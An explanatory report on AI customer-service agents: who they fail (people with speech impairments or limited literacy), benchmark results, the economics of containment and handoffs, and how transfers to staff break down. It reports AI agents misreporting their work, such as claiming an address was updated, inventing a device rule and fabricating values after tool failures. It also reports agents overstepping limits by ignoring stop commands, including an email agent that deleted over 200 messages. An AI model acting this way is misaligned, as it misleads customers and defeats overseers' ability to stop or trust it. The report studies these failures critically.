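Illness can affect speech recognition much more than accent does. People with dysarthria have trouble controlling the muscles they use to speak, often because of cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease or a stroke. Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services on recordings of eight such speakers. For people with mild dysarthria, the leading services got only about 1 or 2 percent of words wrong, as few as for typical speech. For severe dysarthria, every service had an error rate above 51 percent, which is too high for a caller to get much done. Only four of the speakers had severe dysarthria, and the services included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, which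 are now old.

Speech recognition systems also make more errors when a caller stutters. *On the Difficulty of Token-Level Modeling of Dysfluency and Fluency Shaping Artifacts* (2025) contrasts word accuracy of up to 95 percent on fluent speech with high error rates on stuttered speech, and *What Counts as an Error?* (2026) notes that failures become more frequent with more severe stuttering. Published scores can be hard to interpret because researchers disagree about what the correct transcript is. If a caller says "and I got I I got it", a speech therapist wants every repetition transcribed, but a billing agent needs only "and I got it".

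Among older people, dementia seems to affect speech recognition more than age does. In *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026) tested two versions of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, on recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. Error rates were higher for people with dementia, but not for people with mild cognitive impairment, and age had no separate effect. The larger version of Whisper narrowed the gap. The study probably understates the problem, because it excluded people with severe impairment and the participants read from a script, while real callers also have to think of the words. Cohn and colleagues add that an assistant with a fixed time limit may cut off a slow speaker.

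### Language and literacy

People who have trouble with speech recognition can type instead, if they can read and write a language the agent handles well. On Kenya's eCitizen site, that language is mostly English. The Swahili version translates little more than the page headings, and many Kenyans learn English third, after Swahili and the language of their own community. The site also has no audio. One participant, who trained students on a campus, had to read the steps aloud to a visually impaired student and fill in the student's forms.

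Amol and Wanzare think AI could remove much of this barrier by translating official text, summarising it in plain words, reading it aloud and taking spoken answers. Support officers they interviewed favoured translation and summaries, and hoped these would make people less dependent on cafés. Amol and Wanzare also cite an experiment by Johnson and colleagues in which people with reading difficulties read textbook passages more efficiently and understood them better after AI had simplified them. This is good reason to expect language tools to widen access. But the experiment used textbook passages rather than official forms, and Amol and Wanzare haven't yet built their tools or tried them on eCitizen, so the size of any gain is unknown.

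Language coverage is also uneven. OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026) describes a live translator that accepts speech in more than 70 languages and replies in 13. Kenya alone has over sixty native languages. The system may not understand a speaker of a smaller language, or it may understand her question but answer in a language she doesn't speak.

### Being understood

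An agent can receive every word correctly and still not work out what the user needs. In the United States, people looking for food, housing or help with bills can call 211, a free service whose staff made 19 million referrals in 2025. In *HoosierHelp*, Li, Sun and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do similar work. In August 2026 they reported results for seven models, each of which handled 240 text conversations.

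The agent had to ask about the user's situation, search a database of 3,971 services in Indiana and recommend the right ones. It could search by type of service, location, time, application method, required documents and eligibility. Another language model played the user from a profile the agent couldn't see. Some simulated users answered plainly, while others were impatient, rambled, asked for something the agent couldn't do, or contradicted themselves.

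Li and colleagues scored the final recommendation and the search separately, and gave credit only for an exact match. The best model at recommending, Qwen3.7-Max, chose the right services in 67.5 percent of conversations, while the best at searching, GPT-5.4, entered all the user's requirements correctly in 38.75 percent. Agents therefore often reached the right service by luck, after leaving out one of the user's requirements. When the same omission leads to the wrong service, the user may travel to an office that won't accept her documents.

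The agents had the most trouble with users who contradicted themselves. A simulated user might say, "Thursday morning works for me, but I cannot do Thursday morning." If the agent asked what she meant, she would give the correct answer. Every model scored under 15 percent on the search in these conversations. GPT-5.4 recommended the right services to 81 percent of users who answered plainly and 19 percent of those who contradicted themselves.

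Real people contradict themselves when they are frightened, exhausted or speaking a second language, and some people with dementia or a learning disability do it often. The simulated users don't represent any of these groups, and the test compared models only with one another, so it can't show how well 211's own staff would have done. But a clerk who heard a caller contradict themselves about Thursday would probably ask whether Thursday was all right.

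### Having a case the system covers

In half of the HoosierHelp conversations, no service matched what the user first asked for. The agent had to notice the empty search result, ask whether the user could accept another day or place, and search again while keeping the user's other requirements. Li and colleagues use "fallback" for relaxing a search condition in this way, not for reaching a person. GPT-5.4 coped best of the seven models, recommending the right services in 72.5 percent of the conversations with a direct match and 55.8 percent of those without one. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fell from 85 to 38.3 percent. Some agents gave up after the empty search, while others loosened the search too much or forgot what the user had said earlier.

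The database can also cause an agent to miss people. Li and colleagues started with 9,987 records and dropped about 60 percent of them, often because software couldn't reliably interpret the opening hours or the document rules. They did this to make automatic scoring possible, and a live service could be less strict. But any agent that relies on structured records will have trouble with, say, a food bank that opens "most Tuesdays, ring first", which a local volunteer would know about.

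The people who fail at this step may have nothing in common except that their cases are unusual. The customer with the disputed router charge may be fluent, well educated and good with computers, but she will still fail if the agent has no tool for correcting the warehouse log.

### Noticing a wrong answer

A customer who knows that the agent has failed can try again or look for an exit. In one of NatWest's recordings, a customer asked, "How much have I spent at Tesco last year?" and the system transcribed the start as "Hi Monte Santesco". The assistant gave no answer, so a real customer would have known to repeat the question. But the systems also tended to transcribe "60" as "sixteen" or "six". Someone who asked about the last 60 days of spending would then get a total for 16 or 6 days, presented as correct, and might base a decision on it.

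An agent can also say it has done something it hasn't. In one of Ray and colleagues' simulated calls, the agent said, "I've updated your shipping address," but hadn't changed anything, so the customer would find out when the parcel went to her old address.

AI agents can mislead even experienced users. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 publicly reported incidents. One involved Cursor, a coding tool whose users are mostly programmers. Its support agent, which signed its messages "Sam", blamed a login fault on a rule limiting each customer to one device. The rule didn't exist, but the message came from the company's own support channel, so customers believed it, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. In 224 of the 695 incidents, people couldn't tell where information had come from or whether a person had checked it. These counts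 don't show how common such failures are, and public records probably miss the errors in this category that matter most, because people can't report mistakes they haven't noticed.

People who don't know the rules are the least able to catch a mistake. In Kenya, some taxpayers who relied on café attendants ended up with a return declaring no income when they should have claimed an exemption. Someone who can't read the form or understand the language of the reply has to trust an AI agent in the same way.

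People can also prefer a voice agent that completes fewer of their tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* ranks voice models by which ones people prefer after live conversations about simple jobs, such as booking a dental appointment. The top-ranked model, from Google, completed 74.6 percent of the tasks, while an older OpenAI model that ranked fourth completed 89.4 percent.

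### What an average hides

Suppose 1,000 people use an agent. For 950 of them it works 97 percent of the time, and for the other 50 it works 60 percent of the time. The average success rate is

(950 × 0.97 + 50 × 0.60) / 1,000 = 0.9515, or about 95.2 percent.

If everyone makes one request, the 50 people account for 20 of the roughly 48 failures. The service still looks good on average, and losing those 50 people would raise its average success rate by less than two points.

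The gap between the two groups grows when people must go through an agent at several services. Suppose each person needs five services, such as a bank, a broadband company, a clinic, a tax office and a benefits agency, and that success at one is independent of success at the others. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14 percent, for someone in the larger group and 1 − 0.60⁵, or 92 percent, for someone in the smaller group.

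In practice, the failures wouldn't be independent. A man whose speech one agent can't recognise will probably have trouble with the next too, especially if both companies bought the same model. In the extreme case, 20 of the 50 people would fail at all five services and the other 30 at none. The chance of at least one failure would then be 40 percent instead of 92, but those 20 people couldn't use any of the services. Either way, a provider couldn't find them from its own average. It would have to measure success separately for each group.

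### Whether better models will remove the need for a fallback

Many of these results come from models that companies have already replaced, and the technology is improving quickly. Sierra, which created τ-Voice and sells customer service agents, has kept running the test. According to Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, the best voice model completed 30 percent of the tasks in August 2025 and 67 percent in April 2026, while the best text models completed about 85 percent. Much of the gain came from a voice model that reasons before it acts, and OpenAI released one of its own in May. The models in HoosierHelp are also older than today's best, and a capable model seems able to ask a confused user one more question.

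Supporters of agents can add that the gap between groups matters less than how well the worst-served group does. If an agent got one word in a hundred wrong for Scottish callers and one in three hundred for everyone else, the Scottish callers' error rate would be three times as high, but still too low to matter much to them. The leading services have already reached about that level of accuracy for people with mild dysarthria.

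This argument holds for a large share of the failures. Better models should make fewer mistakes in recognising speech, translating, asking follow-up questions and searching. Progress will probably be slowest for people with severe dysarthria and for languages with few recordings to learn from, and it won't be steady. In one of Metzger and colleagues' comparisons, a newer system's error rate for the worst-served accent was 65 percentage points higher than that of an older system from a different company. Service providers also change suppliers, and a change that improves average performance could shut some customers out.

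Other failures don't depend on the model. Someone without a phone or a signal can't reach the agent, however good it is. A better model also won't help a caller without the usual proof of identity, or the router customer, if the provider doesn't let its agent accept other evidence or correct a record. As agents become more reliable, providers could give them more authority, which would remove some of these failures. But providers are unlikely to remove every limit, particularly where fraud is a risk. A customer with a complaint about the agent's decision also needs somewhere else to take it.

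Wrong answers may become rarer but also harder to notice, because a customer who has had fifty correct answers has little reason to check the next one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people whose job was to check automated recommendations came to accept them without much scrutiny.

Averages could also hide who benefits from an improvement. Suppose a new model halves the failures of the 950 people in the example and does nothing for the other 50. The average rises from 95.2 to 96.6 percent, and the smaller group now accounts for 58 percent of all failures, up from 41 percent. The provider would see fewer failures and might conclude that it could close its phone line, even though most of the people who still needed it had no other way to reach the service.

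## Why providers close the other routes

A provider can close its phone line by mistake because it misreads an average. It can also close the line when it understands the figures, because it pays for every call its staff answer, while customers bear most of the harm when nobody answers.

### What the containment rate counts

Suppose 1,000 people open a chat with a company's AI agent. Staff handle 200 of the chats, so the containment rate is 80 percent. Of the other 800 people, 560 get their problem solved, so the agent resolves 56 percent of all requests. Another 140 give up, 60 come back later by phone or email, and 40 accept a wrong answer.

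If a contact with staff costs $8, the company appears to have saved 800 × $8 = $6,400. The 60 people who came back cost it $480 of that, though it may not notice if the phone line logs them as new callers. It saved $1,120 on the 140 who gave up, the same $8 per person as on those the agent helped. Brinsa (2026) makes the same complaint in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, that containment counts a customer who closes the chat without asking for staff as a success.

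A manager whose bonus depends on containment, the share of contacts that end without reaching staff, can improve the agent or make staff harder to reach, and the second is usually quicker. Suppose 200 of 1,000 people use a button to reach staff. If the company hides the button and 100 of them give up, containment rises from 80 to 90 percent, although the agent hasn't solved any more problems. Measuring how many problems are resolved would remove this incentive, but the company would have to find out what happened to people after they left.

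### When a transfer pays

Let q be the chance that the agent fails, L the cost of a failure and h the cost of a human contact. Leaving a request with the agent has an expected cost of q × L. Passing it to a member of staff costs h, assuming that she solves the problem. A transfer therefore pays when

q × L > h, or q > h / L.

If an agent's mistake costs $200 (L) and contact with a person costs $8 (h), a request should go to a person when the agent's chance of error is above 8 / 200, or 4 percent. A request that the agent would get right nine times in ten should therefore still go to a person, because a 10 percent chance of losing $200 is an expected loss of $20, which is more than the $8 contact.

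Now suppose the provider bears only a tenth of the loss, or $20, and the customer bears the rest. The provider's threshold is then 8 / 20, or 40 percent. If the agent has a 20 percent chance of failing, the average total loss is $40, but the provider's share is $4, so it saves money by refusing the transfer.

In the earlier example of 1,000 users, the agent failed 3 percent of the time for 950 people and 40 percent for the other 50. A provider that bore the whole loss from these failures would send the 50 to staff and leave the rest with the agent, but one that bore only a tenth of the loss would just break even by sending the 50 to staff.

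The formula leaves out some reasons to be cautious about transfers. If staff can solve only 80 percent of the requests the agent can't, the threshold rises from 4 to 5 percent. The formula also leaves out waiting time. If a customer would pay $6 to avoid the queue, the threshold becomes (8 + 6) / 200, or 7 percent. A long queue is therefore a reason to leave more requests with the agent, although the provider decides how many people answer the phone.

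The chance of failure also changes during a conversation. Once the agent has given the same useless answer three times, q is close to 1, so even a provider that bears only $20 of the loss should spend $8 on a person. But a provider that bears less than $8 never gains from a transfer, even when it knows that the agent has failed. Its customers can end up in what American officials call a "doom loop", where the agent keeps repeating itself and they have no way out.

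### Competition, liability and reputation

A provider bears more of the loss if customers leave. Suppose one in ten people whom the agent fails leaves, and the provider forgoes $300 in profit for each customer lost. That raises the provider's cost per failure by $30, to $50, and lowers the threshold from 40 to 16 percent.

This works only if customers know what they are choosing. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance, noted in its 2023 report *Chatbots in consumer finance* that people may not discover how hard it is to reach a person until something goes wrong, long after they have picked a bank. Banks that pay for good support then have trouble winning customers with it. And the customer with the disputed router charge can't credibly threaten to leave if only one company offers fast broadband on her street.

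Liability depends on how likely a penalty is as well as its size. In October 2026, New York City proposed a rule that would fine businesses $525 for a first violation and $3,500 for the third and later violations (Sundaram, 2026, *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots*). If one failure in a hundred led to a $525 fine, the expected cost of a failure would rise by $5.25, which would lower the 40 percent threshold only to 32 percent. A $3,500 fine at the same rate would lower it to about 15 percent. In banking, the CFPB has repeatedly found that giving customers inaccurate information can itself be illegal. Private lawsuits add little pressure when the sums are small, since hardly anyone would go to court for $140.

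Damage to an agent's reputation can cost the provider money too. Gartner surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March 2026 and found that only 27 percent would try a chatbot again after a bad experience, IT-Online reports. The others will phone next time, and the company will pay for the call. A company that has closed its phone line also avoids that cost, and the 40 people in the example who accepted a wrong answer won't complain.

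These pressures are weakest where people can't leave. The US government assigns federal student loan borrowers to companies called servicers, which collect their payments. When payments resumed in October 2023 after the pandemic, callers waited an average of 73 minutes, according to the Office of Senator Warren's *Letters to student loan servicers on servicer customer service*. The CFPB student loan ombudsman's 2024 report highlighted complaints from borrowers who had waited an average of eight months for a servicer to resolve their problem. AI agents didn't cause these delays, and complaints chosen for a report are probably worse than most. Still, few companies could keep customers waiting that long if those customers could switch to another company.

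A benefits office has no competitors either. It answers to elected officials, who can be effective when many people complain at once, as members of Congress were over Social Security's phone line. But Indiana took more than two years to end an automated system that was removing needy families from its benefit programmes.

### Friction that discourages claims

A failure can also earn the provider money. If the router customer gives up and pays, the company gains $140. Even if it bears $20 of her other losses, it is $120 better off, so it has no financial reason to spend $8 on a transfer, however likely the failure is.

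Economists call these obstacles sludge. In *Nudge, Not Sludge* (2018), Richard Thaler described a cheap trial subscription to a newspaper that he could cancel only by giving 15 days' notice and phoning London during office hours. Companies can profit from such obstacles because people underestimate them. In *Everyone Believes in Redemption* (2014), Joshua Tasoff and Robert Letzler offered people a payment they had to claim by post. The share who expected to claim it was 49 percentage points higher than the share who did. Reminders didn't narrow this gap, but making the claim easier did.

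Anthony Dukes and Yi Zhu applied a similar idea to customer service in *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers* (2019). In their model, a company gives its first-line staff little authority to pay compensation, so a customer who wants more has to take the trouble to reach a manager. People with smaller grievances stop at the first level, and the company pays out less. An AI agent that can explain a charge but not cancel it would have the same effect at a lower cost.

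Dukes and Zhu also point out that the extra step discourages people with false claims. This is a fair defence of some friction, because a company that refunded everyone who asked would soon attract fraud and have to charge honest customers more. Asking for a courier's receipt is a good way to deter false claims. Making people repeat themselves to a chatbot is a poor one, since it can turn away honest customers who are short of time and still let patient cheats through.

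Intent is hard to prove. The CFPB wrote in 2023 that replacing people with technology "may also be an intentional choice" to increase revenue or reduce write-offs, since software may be less likely to waive a fee. It didn't identify a bank that had done so. A company can also get the same result without planning it. If a team tries two versions of a chat window and keeps the one that costs less, it may choose the version in which more people give up on their refunds.

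Sometimes the friction doesn't seem to benefit anyone. Brinsa quotes an anonymous New Yorker who had to shout at a pharmacy's AI phone system for more than four minutes to leave a message about a prescription. The customer would have been happy with voicemail. A pharmacy gains nothing by losing a prescription, so carelessness is a better explanation than greed.

New York's consumer protection commissioner, Samuel Levine, takes a harsher view, and Sundaram quotes him as saying that companies "hid behind technology to ignore customer complaints, stymie refunds". His department's proposed rule cites new research by Protect Borrowers, a group that campaigns for people in debt, and Columbia Law School's Center for Law and the Economy, according to Protect Borrowers' *NYC Proposes Rule Banning AI Chatbot Abuses* (2026). Protect Borrowers is an advocate in this dispute, so its research deserves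 the same scrutiny as a vendor's. As Brinsa describes it, the rule would make it deceptive to promise customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably send people to menus that don't address their problem. This test is based on how a company treats its customers, which is easier to establish than its motives.

### The 2023 report on bank chatbots

*Chatbots in consumer finance* was an early official account of these problems. By then, all ten of the largest US commercial banks were using chatbots, and the CFPB estimated that more than 98 million people, about 37 percent of the population, had used one in 2022. Most chatbots followed fixed rules or matched keywords, though some banks had begun to try language models.

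The CFPB relied heavily on complaints. One person had received a demand for a debt they didn't owe, and the chat kept telling them to log in to an account they didn't have. Another was trying to make a credit card payment on the day it was due, but the bot sent them in circles, and they expected a late fee and a mark on their credit record. The CFPB also warned that a bot might recognise a dispute only if the customer used particular words, and that a bot that reads out the bank's records is no use to someone who says the records are wrong.

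Complaints can't show how common such failures were. Language models have largely fixed the problem with keywords, but that fix doesn't help someone who has no account to log in to. The CFPB advised banks not to make a chatbot their main channel where it clearly couldn't meet customers' needs, and this advice applies equally to an AI agent.

The report also cited a survey in which 78 percent of people who had used a chatbot still needed a person afterwards. FOX Business' *Banking industry pushes back on CFPB's warning over use of AI chatbots* reports that the banks responded with a poll by the American Bankers Association, in which 95 percent of customers rated their bank's service as good or better. That poll asked about service in general, so a customer who liked their local branch but disliked the chatbot could have given the same answer.

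The CFPB later planned a rule against doom loops in financial services, and the consumer organisation Consumer Reports sent it recommendations. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, such federal efforts had still not succeeded by June 2026.

### What automation can do for customers

Providers also have good reasons to move people to an agent. The CFPB cited reports that chatbots saved companies about $0.70 per interaction, or $8 billion a year. In a competitive market, customers get some of those savings through lower prices. A public office can spend the savings on something else. A phone line that few people use becomes expensive per call, because someone has to be there to answer it. Everybody pays for that through prices or taxes.

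An agent can also shorten the queue for those who need a person. In the example of 1,000 chats, staff deal with 260 people, including the 60 who come back, instead of all 1,000. The remaining cases are probably harder, but if the company keeps even half its staff, each person should get more time and a shorter wait. *Efficient Customer Service Combining Human Operators and Virtual Agents* (Oshrat, Aumann and colleagues, 2022) reports, based on queueing theory, simulations and a user study, that a well-tuned mix of the two can serve more people with shorter waits and leave them more satisfied.

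In *Customer Service Operations*, Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026) ask which channels a company should offer. They interviewed managers and engineers at BlackBeltHelp, which runs support desks for universities, and learned that at least one client had chosen to offer only a chatbot. In their model, a chatbot costs money to train but almost nothing per request, while a live agent earns a wage and can help only one person at a time. The agent tries a series of solutions, and after each failure decides whether to continue or pass the customer to a more expensive expert.

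The company chooses how many people to employ, how well to train the bot and how long staff should keep trying to help each customer. Depending on wages and training costs, the most profitable choice may be staff alone, a bot alone or both. A company that adds a bot doesn't always cut staff. Sometimes it earns more by having staff spend longer with each customer, which improves the service.

This result is encouraging, but it depends on two assumptions that remove the problem described above. The first is that customers know how well each channel performs before they choose one. The second is that the company earns revenue only when it resolves a request, and that a customer it has admitted stays until then, so nobody gives up and pays the $140. The model therefore shows what a company would do if it had to bear the cost of its failures, which is little reassurance to customers of a company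 that doesn't bear it.

### Choosing between a bot and a queue

Experiments in which people have something to gain or lose are better evidence of how customers feel about the agent than the claims of providers, who sometimes say that customers prefer it, or of critics, who say that everybody hates it.

Suppose a chatbot takes two minutes and solves 70 percent of requests, and anyone it fails then waits ten minutes for a person. The expected time is 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 5 minutes, half as long as going straight to a ten-minute queue. Someone who only wanted to save time would try the bot first. In *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025) gave people such choices in online experiments with real money at stake. Participants used the chatbot more when it performed better, but still less often than if they had only minimised their expected time.

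Much of this reluctance came from a dislike of any process with an unreliable first stage that might send people on to a second, and had little to do with computers. Kagan and colleagues call this gatekeeper aversion. The journal version of the paper, *Why Are Customers Averse to Service Chatbots?*, finds that an added dislike of algorithms can make it worse. People also used the chatbot less when the stakes were higher.

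A provider could fairly conclude that some customers who insist on a person are wasting their own time, though the chatbots in these experiments transferred people to staff when they failed, and real customers can't count on that. Kagan and colleagues recommend telling people what the bot can and can't do, and giving those who try it first faster access to staff. If they are right, a provider that wants more people to use its agent has a reason to keep a good way to reach a person, because customers then risk less by trying the agent.

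Some people would rather deal with a machine even when a person is available. In seven experiments with more than 6,000 participants, Jianna Jin and two colleagues found that shoppers preferred a chatbot when buying embarrassing products such as diarrhoea medicine or acne cream, according to Notre Dame's Mendoza College of Business. People asking about an unpaid bill or a first claim for benefits might feel the same way, since stigma is one reason some people don't apply.

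Other people object to the chatbot because of what it implies about their status. *Human Is Gold* (Tatavarthy, Martuza and Thorbjørnsen, 2026) reports three experiments with airline and bank customers in which gold and platinum members reacted worse to chatbots than basic customers did, although both groups got identical results. A company that follows its most valuable customers' wishes might therefore keep its staff for them and leave everyone else, including the people who most need help, with the agent.

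Surveys are less reliable, partly because the companies that pay for them often sell something related. The California Senate Judiciary Committee quotes an executive writing about their own company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81 percent said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than talk to an AI assistant immediately, but only about a quarter would wait more than five minutes. In Gartner's survey, 49 percent of customers said they would have been willing to use a chatbot. Both results fit the vendor Parloa's finding that most people would accept a machine that usually worked. These surveys suggest that many customers will accept an agent for a simple request and won't wait long to avoid one, but none of them measured how long people would wait for a person to cancel a charge that the agent had refused to remove.

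## How a transfer to a person works, and where it breaks

Suppose the broadband company's AI agent has refused to cancel the $140 router charge, but the company employs someone who can. The customer still has to reach that employee. A transfer takes seven steps, from the trigger to the confirmation that the problem is solved, and a fault at any step can send her back to the agent.

### From the trigger to the confirmation

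A transfer can start when the customer asks for a person or when the software detects a problem, such as a third failed attempt. A common fault is that the agent answers "let me talk to someone" with another question or a link to a help page. The provider can prevent this by having ordinary software, rather than the language model, recognise the request and start the transfer.

The system then chooses a queue. The router dispute could belong to billing or to the warehouse, and an agent that doesn't know may guess. In *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), Devanathan, E and colleagues had AI models build customer service agents from the documents of fictional companies. For one test, they deleted the sentence naming the team that handled a certain kind of request. The agents should have left the team blank or passed the case to a person. Instead, the agents built by six of the seven models sent the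 case every time to a team that appeared only in a retired note, and told the customer it had gone there. When an agent doesn't know which team is right, it is safer to send the case to a general queue where someone can redirect it.

Next the customer waits or accepts a callback. She may hang up because nobody has told her how long the wait will be, or miss the callback and lose her place. Staff may never call back, as happened at the Social Security Administration. A provider can estimate the wait for her, retry missed callbacks and carry unmade ones over to the next morning.

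Customers can also leave before the agent has arranged anything. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 34 cases in which the company's policy was to refuse the request, take a callback number and notify a manager. Simulated customers who gave up easily said "never mind" as soon as they heard the refusal. Across 14 models, the share of cases completed correctly fell from 71.6 percent with ordinary customers to 47.7 percent with customers who gave up easily. Offering the callback in the same message as the refusal would probably keep some of them.

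The record should reach the employee before the customer does. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes that a worker who hands tasks to another at the end of a shift should include a summary, the current status, the next action and whatever is blocking progress. The tasks change hands only when the second worker accepts them, so someone is always responsible. The same rule would suit a transfer from an agent. But a summary can repeat the agent's mistake. If it reads "customer disputes valid charge", the clerk may start out believing the charge is valid. He should also have the courier's receipt and the full conversation, and the customer should be able to correct the summary.

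Then the clerk has to know who she is. A reader of the consumer columnist Christopher Elliott complained of having to give his name, address and membership number again, even though the company's log showed that he had already verified them that day. The provider can avoid this by giving the clerk the result of the earlier check, including how and when the agent made it. The clerk needs those details because agents can get the check wrong. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) describes a simulated customer who switched identities mid-conversation. The agent accepted the new name and disclosed that person's order.

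The clerk also needs the authority to act. Another of Elliott's readers couldn't correct the date of a doctor's appointment because the employee kept repeating one scripted phrase, so she took the wrong date. In the router case, the clerk should be able to cancel the charge and correct the warehouse log. If he needs a supervisor's approval, he should get it himself and keep the case in the meantime.

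Finally, somebody has to close the case. Many systems close it when the conversation ends, which may be days before a credit appears on the bill, if it ever does. A better system would keep the case open until the credit appears on the account, and would send the customer a written confirmation with the amount, the date and a way to reopen the case.

### The PayPal loop

Elliott's August 2026 column, *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*, describes a transfer that failed almost at the start. It reports that hackers had emptied Amy Pollick's PayPal account and that she asked the company's automated assistant for help. The assistant told her it was "still in beta testing" and couldn't process her request, and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes", and it repeated the offer word for word. It made the offer four times and she accepted each time, but no person appeared.

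Pollick also wrote to PayPal's executive office and got no answer. She spent two weeks pursuing her $125. When Elliott contacted PayPal on her behalf, the company phoned her, apologised and returned the money. PayPal therefore had employees with the authority to help her, but she reached them only through a columnist.

The assistant had correctly recognised that it couldn't help, so better judgement about when to transfer wouldn't have made a difference. Elliott doesn't report the technical cause. The assistant may have had no working transfer function, or the function may have failed without returning an error. In the tests reported in *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), agents whose tools had failed silently made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10 to 25 percent of cases. When the system told them that the tool had failed, they reported it honestly, and adding one sentence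 to their instructions cut dishonest answers about tenfold. A provider should therefore make a failed transfer return an explicit error, and tell the agent what to do next, such as take a message. The provider can also compare the number of customers who accept a transfer with the number who arrive in a queue, to see how many are lost in between.

Reading the agent's replies wouldn't be enough to find failed transfers. *SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks, counts a reply as a transfer if it connects the customer to a person, opens a ticket for a person to handle, or promises that someone will get in touch. Giving out a phone number or a general support link doesn't count. This distinction is sensible, because a phone number only makes the customer start over. But the check would also count a promised callback that nobody makes.

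In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang and colleagues classify cases like Pollick's as "intervention or handoff failure". Someone notices a problem and tries to stop the agent, override it or reach a person, but the attempt doesn't put a human back in control. They found this in 42 of their 695 incidents, or 6 percent. Most of their examples come from outside customer service. One agent kept deleting a woman's email despite the stop commands she sent from her phone, and had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she reached her computer. An Australian telecoms company's bot kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it.

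The count doesn't measure how common handoff failures are. An exit that depends on the agent can fail when the agent does, and in these incidents people generally regained control from outside the interaction, through a second device, an administrator or, in one case, the police. Pollick did it through a newspaper column.

### What should start a transfer

A customer's request is the clearest trigger for a transfer, since the system doesn't have to infer anything. But relying on requests misses customers who don't know they can ask or haven't noticed that anything is wrong.

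An agent could catch some of these cases by handing over to a person when it doubts its own answer. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a loan, and asked each model whether to act on its answer or leave the decision to a person. The accuracy at which a model was equally likely to do either was an estimated 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for GPT-5-nano, from the same company. A provider that switched models could therefore change the number of transfers sharply without meaning to. The models also overestimated their own accuracy in 66 percent of the comparisons.

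Providers can improve on this. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of asking a person, and let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices rose from 65 to 87 percent. A smaller model that they trained for the task made almost no mistakes when they told it how accurate its prediction was likely to be. It was right about 84 percent of the time without that figure, which a customer service agent seldom has. The models are also older and mostly smaller than the best ones companies use today.

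Counting failed turns lets a system decide when to transfer a customer without relying on the agent to recognize that it might be failing. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a customer service system that counts clarifying questions and requests for a person, and uses fixed rules to decide when to transfer. The counts reset when the subject changes, so that one problem doesn't affect the next, but a customer who rephrases the same problem might also reset them. Because the trigger depends on failed turns, it works only after the customer has wasted some time.

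Signs of distress are harder to measure. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports that an agent for sorting urgent cases was right in more than 90 percent of its transfers and caught more than 90 percent of the people who needed one. But automated and human ratings of qualities such as frustration agreed only about 60 percent of the time.

A field experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, suggests that waiting until a customer is upset to bring in a person is also too slow. In August 2024 the company randomly assigned 302 customer service workers to supervise an AI agent on routine chats and 345 to work without it. Software alerted the supervisor when a problem exceeded the agent's abilities or the customer seemed upset, and supervisors could also step in unprompted. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 11,069 of the agent's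 chats with similar chats that people handled from the start.

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Customers returning within a week | Rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software detected frustration | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Supervisor stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
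| Nobody stepped in | 35.0% | −64.6% | No clear change | −0.86 |

Transfers triggered by frustration tended to come late in the chat. The workers who took over these chats replied more slowly, wrote fewer messages and offered fewer solutions, perhaps because they thought they had already lost the customer. Alibaba didn't assign the triggers at random, so upset customers may have had harder problems. It also didn't separate customers who asked for a person from the rest. Still, the results are a good reason to transfer customers before they get angry.

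Some subjects, such as a hacked account or a death in the family, justify a transfer however confident the agent is. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (2025), which tested a system of medical agents, found that the system asked for human oversight more often when the agents were more confident. The researchers concluded that the system was picking out high-stakes cases. It could also mean that the agents' confidence was a poor guide to risk. Either explanation favours a trigger that doesn't rely on confidence. A list of subjects is easy to write and check, but it will miss customers who describe a serious problem in unexpected words.

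Each of these triggers misses different people, so a provider should let any one of them start a transfer. None of them should be able to block a customer who asks for a person.

### How well agents decide

An agent can transfer too many people as well as too few, so a fair score has to penalise both. Suppose 20 of 100 customers need a person. An agent transfers 25, including 15 of those 20. Its precision, the share of transfers that were needed, is 15 / 25 = 60 percent. Its recall, the share of needed transfers that it made, is 15 / 20 = 75 percent. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents ask a person for missing information, combines the two in a single score, the harmonic mean:

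2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67.

An agent that transferred all 100 customers would have perfect recall but score only 0.33.

The best current models do well when the rules are clear. On the 34 PersonaChatBench cases that required a transfer, Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest share completed correctly, at 96.3 percent, followed by Fable 5.1 at 94.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra at 91.2 percent. MiniMax M3, which ran with its reasoning switched off, had the lowest, at 17.1 percent. Most of the 20 models usually made the right decision about the request itself and more often failed by skipping a required check or ending the case wrongly.

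The same models also made needless transfers. In some conversations, the customer asked why the problem had happened after the agent had already approved and carried out a request. The only explanation in the records was that it was an error. Instead of telling the customer that, many agents offered a manager. Deng and colleagues found that 31.2 percent of these conversations ended in a transfer, compared with 3.8 percent when the customer didn't ask why.

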